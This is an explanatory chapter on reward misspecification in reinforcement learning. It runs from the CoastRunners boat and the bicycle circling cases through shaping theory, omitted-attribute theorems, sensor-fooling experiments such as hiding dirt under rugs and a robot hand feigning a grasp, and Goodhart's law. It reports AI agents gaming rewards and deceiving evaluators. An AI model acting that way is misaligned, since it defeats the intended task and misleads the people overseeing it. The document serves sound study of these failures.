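In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres away, and one neural network kept the bicycle upright while another steered, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024). Marklund and colleagues recount that when the agent was rewarded for moving closer to the goal, it rode in circles and never completed the task.

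If the bicycle earns 1 point for every metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for riding away, it can keep earning points by riding in circles. On a circle d metres across, it earns about d points per lap of πd metres, which is about a third as much per metre as riding straight. It would have to circle for about 3.1 km to match the 1,000 points of the direct ride, but after that it could go on earning. In a short episode, or with heavy discounting, riding straight would earn more, but an agent that had only just learned to stay upright might still settle on circling.

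*Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* notes that about twenty years later, researchers with newer algorithms trained a single agent to balance and steer to the target without shaping. The extra reward in the earlier work had compensated for a weak learning method.

The best-known case is a boat in the video game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in the OpenAI post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that this score would reflect how well the agent raced.

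The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more than human players on average. The post adds that finishing the course normally cannot produce such a high score. The agent outscored people while racing far worse, so by Ng's helicopter test from the first section, the fault lies in the reward.

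*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems. Dharna, Lu and colleagues point out that a reward for collecting items along a path can misdirect an agent if the items reappear. They doubt that the boat would have circled on a course without the lagoon or with its targets in slightly different places. A designer can't see this problem from the formula "points per target" alone, because the problem depends on the map.

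Their collection includes another one-sided reward, from a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. Teams of agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One type of enemy regenerates its shields over time, and the agents lost no reward when this happened, as in the bicycle example. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped build the benchmark, reports that the agents let these enemies recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing them off.

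### A key picked up 297 times

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) measured this repetition in a controlled experiment. In a small grid world called DoorKey, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Success earns a reward of at most 1, and less if it comes late. Metoyer added a fixed bonus for intermediate events such as picking up the key, and let the agent earn it again by dropping the key and picking it back up.

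In all 20 training runs, the agent learned to exploit the bonus by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. It picked up the key about 297 times per episode, and the pickups and drops together took nearly 600 of the 640 steps. The bonuses added up to a reward of about 77 per episode, so the reward for finishing hardly mattered. In control runs that gave each bonus only once per episode, agents solved the task.

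Paying once limits the total an agent can collect, but it can still distort the route. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes agents that move between street-level panoramas and count as having arrived within 100 metres of the goal. To guide them, the designers gave early rewards within 200 metres:

early reward = (goal reward) × (200 − distance) / 100

up to the full goal reward. Two panoramas at 150 metres are therefore worth as much as arriving. To stop agents from harvesting these rewards near the goal, the designers gave each one only once, and only when the agent was getting closer. The paper acknowledges that an agent could still earn slightly more by taking a longer path, which passes more panoramas.

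*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that language models trained with partial credit for their reasoning also often repeat early steps that are known to earn it. In a calculus problem, the researchers subtracted a penalty when the grading model flagged circular reasoning. This works only if the grading model detects the repetition.

### The shaping theorem

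A more general remedy is to charge for lost progress at the same rate as the reward for gaining it. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that this can be done without changing which policies are best. The designer first chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state s that says how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the original reward plus

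F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse.

The proof adds up the extra reward over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last. A sum that collapses in this way is called telescoping, and it leaves

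total extra reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The second term depends only on where the episode starts, which no policy can change. If the first term is zero, the extra reward shifts the return of every policy from that start by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. This also holds in unpredictable environments, because the sum reduces to these two terms for every possible sequence of states.

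If the potential for the robot on the grid is minus the number of steps to the goal, and there is no discounting, a step towards the goal earns 1 and a step away earns −1. The four-step circle earns 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so 25 laps earn nothing. The direct route still earns 10 for its ten steps and 10 for arriving. A detour earns the same 20, because the −1 for each extra step away is cancelled by the 1 for the step back.

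With a discount factor of 0.99, a lap that starts ten steps from the goal earns about 0.39 instead of 0. But the extra reward from endless laps has a discounted total of only 10, the same as on the direct route, so the agent gains no advantage by circling.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that this form is necessary if a designer wants the guarantee without knowing how the environment works. The undiscounted case shows why. If every loop earns zero extra reward, all routes between two states must earn the same amount. Otherwise, going out by one route and back by the other would earn something in one direction. Each state's potential can then be defined as the extra reward collected on the way there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying all the changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies.

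### What the conditions rule out

The potential must be a fixed function of the state. If it depends on whether the agent has already visited a room, the state must include that history. The γ in the formula must also equal the discount factor used in training. If the designer leaves γ out for the grid robot but trains with 0.99, the extra reward is worth about 9.6 on the direct route and 1.0 for endless circling. This mistake happens to favour the goal, but the two totals are no longer equal, so they don't cancel when the behaviours are compared, and the theorem doesn't apply.

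The remaining condition concerns the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T). In a task that never ends, this term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero, including the state in which time runs out. Suppose a pit is one step from the robot's goal, and falling in ends the episode with no reward. The table compares three ways the episode can end, without discounting.

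| How the episode ends | Original reward | Total if the final distance counts | Total if every ending counts as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot reaches the goal | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| It falls into the pit | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Time runs out at the starting point | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the middle column of totals, the robot earns 9 more for falling into the pit than for staying where it is, although the original reward is the same for both. In the last column, every total is exactly 10 higher than under the original reward, so the differences between outcomes are unchanged. For this to work, a robot that is still ten steps from the goal when time runs out must receive 10 on its final step, which looks odd.

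Sometimes a designer wants the final potential to count. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that answer questions by inspecting a series of images. A checking program tracks which subgoals the agent has established with valid evidence, and the potential is essentially the weighted share of subgoals completed. At each step the agent earns the change in this share, without discounting, so its total reward is its progress by the end, minus penalties for errors. Losing a piece of evidence and finding it again earns no net reward.

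A cumulative version rewarded the agent at every step for the whole share of subgoals completed. Rewarding only the change in that share raised the proportion of fully completed tasks by 3.2 percentage points. The gain was modest, probably because the cumulative reward is also highest when the agent completes every subgoal early and keeps it completed, so it does not encourage the kind of loop that trapped the boat.

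### A preserved optimum can still be a bad one

The theorem shows that adding potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are best under the original reward, even if that reward is faulty. If the designers of the boat experiment had kept the game's score and added a potential for progress around the course, circling in the lagoon would still have earned more reward than finishing the race. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) used potential-based shaping with a faulty cleaning reward, and the agent still delivered no dirt to the bin.

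The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, adding this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting the agent's estimates of future reward at the potential instead of at zero. The potential is a first guess, so its quality affects how fast the agent learns. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that if the potential equals the true value of each state, the value that remains to be learned is zero everywhere. The problem would then be almost trivial, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task.

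A poorly chosen potential can slow learning. If a wall stands between the robot and its goal, and the only door is behind the robot, a potential based on straight-line distance penalizes it for every step towards the door. The route through the door is still the best one, but early in training the robot has to take these penalized steps before it discovers that.

Metoyer's experiments suggest that agents can also fall into loops that earn no net reward. Metoyer replaced the fixed bonuses with three "needs", numbers that grow over time and fall when the agent sees something new, picks up an object or changes the state of a door. The reward was the reduction in an overall measure of need, so it also telescoped. The total reward could never exceed the starting level of need, 0.75, however often the agent relieved its needs. On each of 200 layouts, Metoyer found a solution that earned more total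 reward than any policy that failed to solve the task.

Even so, in nine of ten DoorKey runs with the fastest-growing needs, the agent ended up repeating rewarded events. In replays, it repeatedly tried to pick up and drop the key. It kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, and its extra reward was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. At half that growth rate, 9 of 20 runs ended this way, but none did when Metoyer switched off advantage normalisation, a common rescaling of the learning signal. In a second task, agents picked up the key repeatedly for a while, then almost all stopped. Since the best policies under this reward solve the task, the fault lay in how the agents learned.

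An action that reset all three needs at once hurt performance more. Agents with this action solved DoorKey in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 for agents without it, although the limit of 0.75 still held. In one setting, Metoyer then penalized the agent 0.1 for each use of the action, and it solved the task in all 20 runs.

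## Missing terms and sensors that can be fooled

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it cannot make up for a term the designer forgot. Even with sensible weights, thresholds and bonuses, a reward can mislead an agent if it omits something people care about or if its sensors can register an improvement that has not happened.

### What the sum leaves out

Leaving something out of a reward matters when the agent can earn more reward by using that thing up. Many other omissions are harmless. A delivery robot's reward needs no term for the colour of the walls, because the robot gains nothing by repainting them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the harmful case mathematically.

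In their model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers called attributes. People's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where the constraint function C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's proxy rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and in the long run pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

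Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

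Suppose all four attributes start at 5 and none can fall below 0. Their squares already add up to 100, so the system can raise revenue and engagement only by lowering diversity and well-being. The proxy is highest when diversity and well-being are both 0 and the other two are √50, or about 7.07. By then the proxy has risen from 10 to 14.1, and total utility has fallen from 20 to 14.1.

That starting state is the best possible one, so any change makes things worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead imagine a starting state with high diversity and well-being, where optimisation helps at first. The table illustrates this with invented starting values.

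| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy and total utility rise together through the third row, so a designer who checked both up to that point would conclude that the proxy worked. When the proxy makes its final rise, from 14 to 14.14, total utility falls by 1.86.

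### Why the neglected attributes fall

Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes and omits at least one. If the state of the world settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Suppose that well-being, which the proxy omits, had settled above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue, which the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the system would not have finished optimising.

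Hitting the floor does not always lower utility. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below 4, the recommender ends with a utility of 19.7, above its starting value of 16 in the table.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. It requires that for every utility level u, however low, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If this holds, then for every such proxy and every omitted attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that optimisation eventually drives utility to u or below.

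The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. The set of acceptable states is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy value. If the floor is low enough, the robot can start from that state and raise the proxy further by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a mentioned one. The proxy is then higher than in any acceptable state, so a robot that keeps raising it must end up in states worse than u.

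The converse of the theorem also holds. If the set extends to infinity for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy and a route for the robot along which the proxy rises as far as possible while utility keeps returning to at least u.

The recommender cannot show an unlimited loss. The square of a negative number grows as the number falls, so pushing well-being below 0 would use up resources instead of freeing them. A simpler invented example does show it. Two attributes x and y share a budget, x + y ≤ 0, and each extra unit of an attribute is worth half as much as the one before:

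U = 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ

x and y both start at 0, where utility is 0, and the proxy includes only x. Moving one unit from y to x lowers utility to −0.5, moving five lowers it to about −30, and moving ten lowers it to about −1,022. The transfers continue until y reaches its floor.

The example depends on diminishing returns. Utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the benefit of another unit of an attribute shrinks towards zero relative to the resources it takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is enough for Theorem 2, as long as the resources needed for an extra unit don't shrink towards zero. The assumption of diminishing returns is common in economics, and it suits many things people value. For example, a city with many roads and almost no clean air gains little from more roads.

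Both theorems are about the long run, so we cannot tell from them how quickly the harm comes or whether a real agent would get far enough to cause it. Pan and colleagues' traffic and epidemic simulations give some evidence on this.

### When an omission does no harm

If U were x + y in the two-attribute example, moving units from y to x would leave utility at 0. An omission is also harmless if the agent leaves the missing attributes alone. Suppose the recommender starts with some resources unused, with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two attributes at 5. If it must keep diversity and well-being at 5, it can raise revenue and engagement only to 5 each, and utility rises from 12 to 20. When the omitted attributes stay fixed, a proxy that matches the true utility at those fixed values rises only when the true utility rises. But the designer then has to stop the agent from affecting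 a large and partly unknown set of things, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard.

They also consider a person who updates the proxy as the world changes. The proxy should mention the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility from an attribute relative to the resources it uses:

sensitivity = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

For the recommender, this sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). In the first row of the table, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the original proxy is the right one to start with. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are equal and optimization should stop. Improvement is guaranteed only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only as far as the proxy requires. Without that assumption, the robot might greatly reduce well-being for a tiny gain in revenue,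 and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that listing everything that matters from the start would take too much information when the agent is very capable. The paper studies fixed proxy rewards that depend only on outcomes, and counts how many bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent produces catastrophic results unless that number is impractically large. "Catastrophic" means worse than a threshold that is itself below what an agent could achieve while knowing nothing about the world or the goal.

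An untrained humanoid robot would fall over and lie there harmlessly, while a superintelligent one that maximises an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The result assumes that the outcomes an arbitrary reward favours are nearly always much worse for people than the world as it is, and that the agent knows its environment well enough to bring them about. An agent with limited abilities can avoid catastrophe and still be useful.

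### Dirt under the rug

Adding the missing term helps only if a sensor can measure it. Osei built a small cleaning task to study what happens when the sensor can be fooled. A robot works on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a disposal bin. On each of 40 steps, it can move in one of four directions, vacuum, or put a rug over dirt in its current cell. It can carry one load of dirt at a time, which it empties by vacuuming on the bin's cell.

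A simple sensor counts the cells that are empty or covered by a rug. It reads 20 at the start and at most 24. The true reward is 1 for each load that reaches the bin, so the maximum is 4.

Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered the dirt ended with a sensor reading of 24.0 and a true reward of 0. The policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged a reading of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. The sensor readings were too close to distinguish the two policies, and covering the dirt takes fewer steps.

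Osei then trained a neural network with Q-learning on one fixed layout for 500 episodes. The network earned reward for each rise in the reading, plus potential-based shaping that guided it towards dirt and the bin. Its final policy covered two patches of dirt and delivered none, reaching a reading of 23 and a true reward of 0.

### A penalty for hiding dirt

To repair the reward, Osei added a penalty of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt on the last step. Training subtracts twice this penalty from the reward, a simple form of constrained learning. The table shows what each patch of dirt contributes, leaving out shaping and discounting.

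| What happens to the dirt | Change in reading | True reward | Cost | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The robot picks it up but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The robot leaves it on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change in the reading equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up all four patches gives an exact identity for each episode:

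proxy total = true total + cost total

Here the proxy total is the rise in the reading, not the reading itself. The identity implies that if a designer could stop an episode once the cost reached K, the true total would never fall more than K below the proxy total. Osei did not test this hard limit.

The repaired agent also reached a reading of 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads. Osei attributes the shortfall to inefficient movement near the edges of the grid and describes the policy as free of both exploits. But the agent's total cost was 1, and since it covered nothing, it must have ended the episode with an undelivered load. It may have run out of time on the way to the bin.

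Discounting is another possible explanation. The penalty for an undelivered load comes on the last step, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the robot picks up dirt 30 steps before the end, it earns 1 immediately, while the later penalty is discounted to about 0.43. The robot can therefore gain by picking up a load and keeping it, whereas the penalty for covering dirt applies immediately.

The published figures for the original agent are also slightly inconsistent. A reading of 23 means three cells changed, but the paper's check of the identity includes only two, both covered. A third load that the robot picked up and never delivered would explain the difference, and the identity would then hold as 3 = 0 + 3.

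The experiment shows clearly that a trained agent can find and use a gap between a sensor's readings and the world, but it is weaker evidence for the repair. Osei used a single layout and reported one final policy for each method. The repaired agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the original agent, so the penalty alone was apparently not enough.

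Using the cost term also requires the designer to know in advance how the agent cheats and to be able to detect it. Because the proxy minus the cost exactly equals the true reward, a designer who can compute both terms has already solved the measurement problem, even though the agent never receives the true reward directly. The identity would fail if the robot could instead push dirt behind a cupboard, where the sensor cannot detect it, because the reading would rise while the cost term stayed the same.

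### Fooling a camera

A person watching through a camera can be fooled in the same way as a cheap sensor. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand and a program learned a reward from their choices. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

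A measurement can also cover too short a time. In another case from the collection, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and selects designs, to build a circuit that oscillates 25,000 times a second. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was picking up radio signals from nearby computers, and these looked stable over the 2 milliseconds that the scoring system sampled.

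The sensor is now often a neural network. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies to open the middle drawer of several, using a reward model called Robometer, which estimates the probability that the robot has succeeded from eight camera frames and the instruction. In simulation, training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6 points.

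The researchers then ran the policies on a physical robot arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training.

| Training | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer could barely distinguish opening the right drawer from opening the wrong one, although the success rate and the usual accuracy test both suggested that it worked. Given one success and one failure from the original policy, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time, but most failures barely move a drawer and are easy to recognise. When the failure was an opened wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, little better than guessing. Wrong-drawer runs also scored far above most other failures, so training replaced those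 other failures with a mixture of right and wrong drawers.

The corrected images in the last row show the same run, but with every object that the instruction does not name returned to its original position. The wrong drawer, which started partly open, therefore appears unmoved, and opening it further earns no extra reward. This method needs no human labels, but it requires redrawing the scene accurately, which the researchers could do because they trained in simulation.

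### Sensors that fail past a limit

Real sensors often work well in ordinary conditions and fail in extreme ones. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) added such faults to standard simulated robots. A four-legged robot received a false bonus when its contact force and forward speed were both high, imitating a motion sensor pushed past its range. A running robot received one when its front was low and its speed was high, as if an optical speed sensor had failed. These bonuses are unintended threshold flags. Random movements rarely trigger them, so a short test of the reward would probably miss them. The ordinary learning algorithms found and exploited them.

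In another task from "AI Safety Gridworlds", an agent waters tomatoes that dry out at random. One cell contains a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato, and the agent learns to go there instead of watering.

The proposed remedy is to check new experiences before the agent learns from them. If a reward differs noticeably from the agent's prediction, the system trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. Across seven tasks, agents with this check performed about as well as those trained on the true reward.

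The check needs initial experience without exploits, because otherwise the agent has no basis for judging what is suspicious. In the tomato task, it also needs a model of the world that the bucket does not distort. On the simulated robots, the check made training 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Opryshko and colleagues note that it might not have stopped the boat that circled in the lagoon, because if the agent has already learned to value hitting targets, hitting more of them looks like progress.

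In Metoyer's experiments, the agent could set the reading directly with the action that reset its three needs. In a second task, which was to find a key and a locked door, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with this action and 20 of 20 without it. Here too, solving the task would have earned more reward than resetting alone. In one comparison on the original task, agents with no needs signal succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, while those that could reset the signal succeeded in 1 of 20. An extra sensor can therefore be worse than none if the agent controls its reading.

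### Corrupted reward channels

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe all of these problems with one model. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. The agent receives an observed reward instead:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The corruption function C_s maps the true reward in state s to the reward the agent observes. In most states it might change nothing. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so C_s turns every true reward there into 1. Averaging repeated readings does not help, because the error is the same every time.

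They measure performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. Their main impossibility result is that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any agent could suffer.

The proof pairs every world with a mirror image. If a state has a true reward of 0.9 in one world, it has 0.1 in the other, and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same reward in both. The agent can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in each. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so if it earns 80 in one, it earns 20 in the other. A robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead has no better guarantee, because the reward for cakes might be the corrupted one.

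Some assumption about the sensors is therefore necessary, but a modest one may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues next suppose that only a few states are corrupt, that many states have high true rewards, and that the agent can move freely and stay wherever it likes. They construct cases in which an ordinary agent still has nearly the worst possible regret, as does an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. Both agents learn about the shower's reward only while in the shower, so nothing they observe elsewhere can contradict the reward they observe there.

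Their experiment tested a Q-learning agent on a small grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The agent strongly favored the corrupt tile. It averaged about 0.92 in observed reward per step, but its true reward was about 0.01 with one goal tile and no higher with four.

### Why several sensors help

An agent may do better if it can learn about a state from elsewhere, as when the household robot asks someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a place known to be reliable or from more than 2q places, of which at most q are corrupt. Reliable observations all agree, and with more than 2q observations they are always the majority. Three places are therefore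 enough if at most one is corrupt, and five are enough if at most two are.

For the patrol robot, the sources could be sensors instead of places. Suppose it decides whether a room is on fire by a majority vote of its own smoke sensor, a heat sensor in the ceiling and a camera in the corridor. If at most one is wrong, the majority is still right. The robot then gains nothing by staying at a spot where steam sets off its smoke sensor.

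The sensors must fail for different reasons. If each of three sensors is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If steam makes all three fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single sensor. Three cameras above Osei's grid would all miss dirt under a rug, but a scale under the bin would show that no dirt had arrived.

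Even 2.8% can be too optimistic for a trained agent, because training leads it towards situations that produce errors. The theorem avoids this problem by limiting how many sources can be wrong instead of how often they are wrong. But it assumes that the agent cannot change which ones are wrong. A robot that can cover one camera may be able to cover all three, and Everitt and colleagues leave that case open.

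## Why stronger optimisation widens the gap

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, the proxy and total utility rose together at first, then utility fell while the proxy kept rising. With many faulty rewards, a short training run or a small network similarly improves both the proxy and the true reward, but stronger optimisation then leads to behaviour that scores higher on the proxy and that the designer does not want.

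### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. All four can affect a weighted sum.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals the true value plus an error, choosing the highest score also selects for a large error. Suppose the patrol robot's score measures a room's danger with some error, and that danger and error are independent across rooms, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A room that scores 3 above average is then, on average, only 1.5 above average in danger. The robot should still go to the room with the highest score, because no other room has a higher expected danger. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat, since the designer can use Bayes' rule to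 work out how far to mark down a high score.

Noise does more damage when very large errors are fairly common. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how likely very large discrepancies are. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

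To see why the tail matters, suppose the patrol robot's sensor has failed in one room in 1,000, and the score there is the maximum however safe the room is. The table shows what happens as the robot chooses from more rooms, with danger measured in standard deviations above the average room.

| Rooms to choose from | Chance that a failed sensor decides the choice | Average danger of the chosen room |
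|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

Having more rooms to choose from helps at first, but with 10,000 rooms the robot does no better than picking one at random. It would do worse than random if sensors failed mainly in safe rooms, such as steamy kitchens.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This sometimes happens because the designer's formula was too simple. Suppose a hospital delivery robot's reward gives speed a weight of 1, while the true value of a speed v is v − 0.2v², because fast trips spill food. The designer has only watched the robot below 1 m/s, where the squared term is small. The reward ranks speeds correctly up to 2.5 m/s, where the true value reaches its peak of 1.25. At 5 m/s the true value has fallen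 back to 0, but the reward has risen to 5.

The relationship can also change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can tolerate. The simulated robots exploited this kind of fault to earn false bonuses when contact force and speed were both high. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional form because the change is sharp.

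Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on a correlation without checking what causes what. Delivery robots that have driven further have usually delivered more meals, so a designer might add a term for distance driven. But the deliveries caused the distance, and a robot can also raise this term by driving up and down an empty corridor. Two measures can also correlate because they share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a learned reward that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

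Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. If the hospital ranks delivery requests by a score that adds 5 for anything marked urgent, staff who want their parcels soon will mark everything urgent, and the mark will no longer show which requests are urgent. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred them for the money. In their model, the agent finds a cause of the measure that had stayed constant and changes it. A reinforcement-learning agent is in much the same position, since its reward gives it an incentive to do this. In Osei's cleaning task, the number of clean-looking cells is a fair measure as long as nothing covers the dirt, but the trained robot covered the dirt with rugs.

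### Nearly every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues proved that optimisation can turn almost any simplified reward against the designer's goal if the agent may use any policy, including those that act partly at random. Two reward functions are then always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

In the cleaning robot example, the true reward is 1 for each of the three rooms cleaned. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room. It is no longer safe once the robot can clean a room with some probability.

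| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and clean the attic nine times in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A robot that gives up the kitchen to clean the attic every time gains 0.1 on the proxy and loses 0.9 in true reward. The misweighted proxy fails in the same way. It assigns 1 to each room, although the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, so it scores cleaning the attic every time (proxy 1, true value 1) above cleaning the kitchen nine times in ten (proxy 0.9, true value 1.8).

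The condition is so strict because returns are linear. A policy's occupancy measure η(s, a) records how often, with discounting, the policy takes action a in state s. The expected return is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × η(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. This is another weighted sum, with the rewards as weights. Policies with the same proxy return therefore lie on a flat surface, and so do policies with the same true return. If the two surfaces are not parallel, they cross, and between them lies a wedge of changes that raise the proxy and lower the true reward. A policy that gives every action some probability can change slightly in any direction, so it can always move into the wedge.

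The wedge of directions that raise the proxy but lower the true reward can be very thin. If the directions in which the two rewards increase fastest are 10 degrees apart, one in 18 of the directions that raise the proxy lowers the true reward. At 1 degree, the figure is one in 180. The wedge disappears only when the angle is zero.

Skalse and colleagues also give an argument that needs no geometry. Suppose two rewards have the same best policy and the same worst policy, and the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode to decide which of these two policies to follow. The more often the coin picks the best policy, the more the agent earns on both rewards. Now suppose another policy earns as much on the proxy as a coin that picks the best policy 60% of the time, and as much on the true reward as an 80% coin. A 70% coin then beats that policy on the proxy and loses to it on the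 true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. To avoid this, the coin that matches a policy on the proxy must also match it on the true reward, for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

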